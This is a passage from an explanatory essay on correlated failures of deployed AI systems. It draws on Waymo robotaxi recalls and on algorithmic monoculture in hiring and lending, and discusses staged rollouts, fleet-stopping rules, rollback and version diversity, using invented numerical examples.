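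The school-bus recall doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Koopman holds that any mistake by a driverless car means it met something it was under-trained on, unless equipment is defective. But the cars in the recall had begun to yield to the bus before they drove off. Waymo says two functions that were harmless on their own interacted badly. If that is right, more pictures of school buses might not have helped. Neither of the two full filings states whether a learned component or ordinary code was at fault, so the recalls are evidence about driving systems that contain learned components, and only indirectly about learned faults.

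Even a perfect repair may remove only a small part of the risk, as with the rarely triggered faults in Adams's study of IBM software. Koopman thinks driving involves so many rare situations that companies can't catch them all, and that together these situations carry a risk too large to ignore.

The IEC 61508 committee assumes that a design change removes a systematic failure completely. That assumption looks unsafe for robotaxis. After repairing a fault, a company still needs to estimate how often the same behaviour will recur and plan for it.

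### When copies of a model judge people

Unlike a road hazard, a job applicant gives every employer nearly the same input, so a shared fault can make their systems fail together without a citywide event.

Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and that 10,000 qualified people apply to all five. On average, each person receives one wrongful rejection:

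| | Wrongful rejections per person | Qualified people whom all five reject |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' mistakes are independent | 1 | 3 |
| All five use the same model | 1 | 2,000 |

Every employer has the same error rate in both rows, so an audit of one employer at a time could not tell them apart.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this problem algorithmic monoculture. In Cohen and colleagues' summary, Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier but independent evaluators would.

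An invented example with two lenders shows how this can happen. All the applicants would repay their loans. A commercial algorithm wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, while each lender's own staff wrongly reject 25 per cent, independently of the algorithm and of the other lender's staff. Applicants whom both lenders accept choose between them at random. The lenders then serve these shares of the applicants:

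| | Lender B uses the algorithm | Lender B uses its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lender A uses the algorithm | A 45%, B 45% | A 56%, B 41% |
| Lender A uses its staff | A 41%, B 56% | A 47%, B 47% |

Each lender serves more customers with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then serves 45 per cent of good borrowers, instead of the 47 per cent it would serve if neither used the algorithm. The share of good borrowers whom both lenders reject rises from 6 to 10 per cent. The algorithm is more accurate than either lender's staff, so the loss comes entirely from both lenders making the same mistakes.

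Lenders can exclude the same people even if they don't use the same finished model. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced outcome homogenisation, a measure of how far separate systems exclude the same individuals. According to Cohen and colleagues, their results support the idea that shared components, such as a common pretrained model, make this exclusion worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues found correlated résumé ratings among 20 language models, which also suggests that employers who buy from different suppliers may get similar mistakes.

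In markets where applicants and institutions choose each other, monoculture can also help applicants identify places that would suit them, but it makes outcomes more variable, especially for high-risk individuals (Peng and Garg, 2024, as described by Cohen and colleagues). Employers that share a model may still set different pass marks or ask for different information, which would let some applicants through. Rejection by every lender isn't an error if the borrower can't repay. The objection to monoculture is strongest where the model is wrong about a person who has no way to appeal.

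Equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can achieve diversity in principle, but often don't if they follow standard training methods without aiming for it.

### Releasing an update in stages

A company can install a new version on a few cars first and on the rest later. Suppose that the version contains a fault that makes each car fail once in 1,000 days, independently of the others. Engineers recognise the pattern after three failures and then need 30 days to repair it:

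| Cars with the new version | Average time to three failures | Further failures during the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 days | 1.5 |
| 500 | 6 days | 15 |
| 4,488 | 16 hours | 135 |

The first three failures happen with or without staging. Staging mainly limits the failures that follow while engineers look for the cause, and that period can be long. Waymo took 44 days from the first known school-bus event to the first updated cars. Failures also appear slowly in a small first stage, so a company that moves on after two weeks with 50 cars has only about an even chance of having seen any failure.

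In the school-bus case, about four weeks passed between the release date and broad deployment in mid-September, but the fault did not come to light in that time. The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo also released the repair in stages, over 12 days. This was a reasonable precaution in case the repair was faulty, but it left some cars on the old version for longer. The last of the 12 citations linked to the fault dates from 14 November, during the rollout.

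Staging can't reveal a problem that appears only at full scale. If the power fails during a trial with 50 cars, 50 remote assistants can help all of them within five minutes, and the trial looks like a success. To find the overload, the company would have to rehearse it, for example by simulating hundreds of requests at once and timing the response. Koopman urges companies to plan this way for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

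### Stopping the fleet or going back a version

An operator can use a rule for stopping the fleet before anyone knows the cause of the failures. In the invented fleet, if failures were independent and spread evenly over the day, five or more would happen in the same hour only about once in 70 years. Five in an hour is therefore strong evidence of a common trigger, and the operator could pause the service at once. For a more dangerous event, such as a car driving among road workers, the limit could be two. On 18 May, a rule that kept all cars off the affected freeway after the second entry might have prevented up to five more, if Waymo learned of the first entries in time.

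The rule also has to define what stopping means. If every car halts where it is, the cars will block the streets as they did in the power cut. They can instead finish their trips, refuse new ones and return to the depot, as most did in San Francisco according to Waymo. Restricting where or when the cars drive is usually better than stopping them completely. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo maintains, then taking all of them off the road also makes travel less safe. Waymo's freeway pause left the cars working on ordinary streets. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, NHTSA records that Waymo similarly tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a remedy.

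Rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version, is a good option when a known release introduced the fault. It would probably have stopped the school-bus behaviour sooner, but would also have undone whatever else the August release had improved. It would have been less useful for the work zones. The June recall covers driving systems produced since March 2022, so Waymo may have had no earlier version without the fault.

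### Running different versions

A company could also keep two versions in service, each on half of its cars. If the versions fail independently, but all cars with the same version fail together, the standard deviation of daily failures in the invented fleet falls from 142 to 100. The average stays at 4.5 failures a day. A bad day usually affects 2,244 cars instead of 4,488, but bad days come twice as often.

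The gain is modest and the drawbacks are considerable. Engineers have to test and maintain both versions, and each version accumulates road experience only half as fast. Two versions from one company would probably also share training data and requirements. Even separate companies can repeat each other's mistakes. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked cars.

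The article proposes that regulators adopt a practice from aviation. When one operator's cars show a dangerous behaviour, every other operator would have to test its own cars for it and correct it by a deadline. This would spread the benefit of a repair without requiring companies to use the same software. The effect in the United States would be limited for now, because Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of robotaxi rides there.

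Running different software versions in different robotaxis also does little to protect a pedestrian, who usually meets only one of them. But if employers use different hiring models, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may be accepted by another. The case for identical copies is therefore stronger for robotaxis than for hiring or lending. Waymo needed only two weeks in June to update 3,871 cars. A supplier can correct a hiring model just as quickly, but the correction doesn't help people whom every employer has already rejected unless someone reopens their applications.
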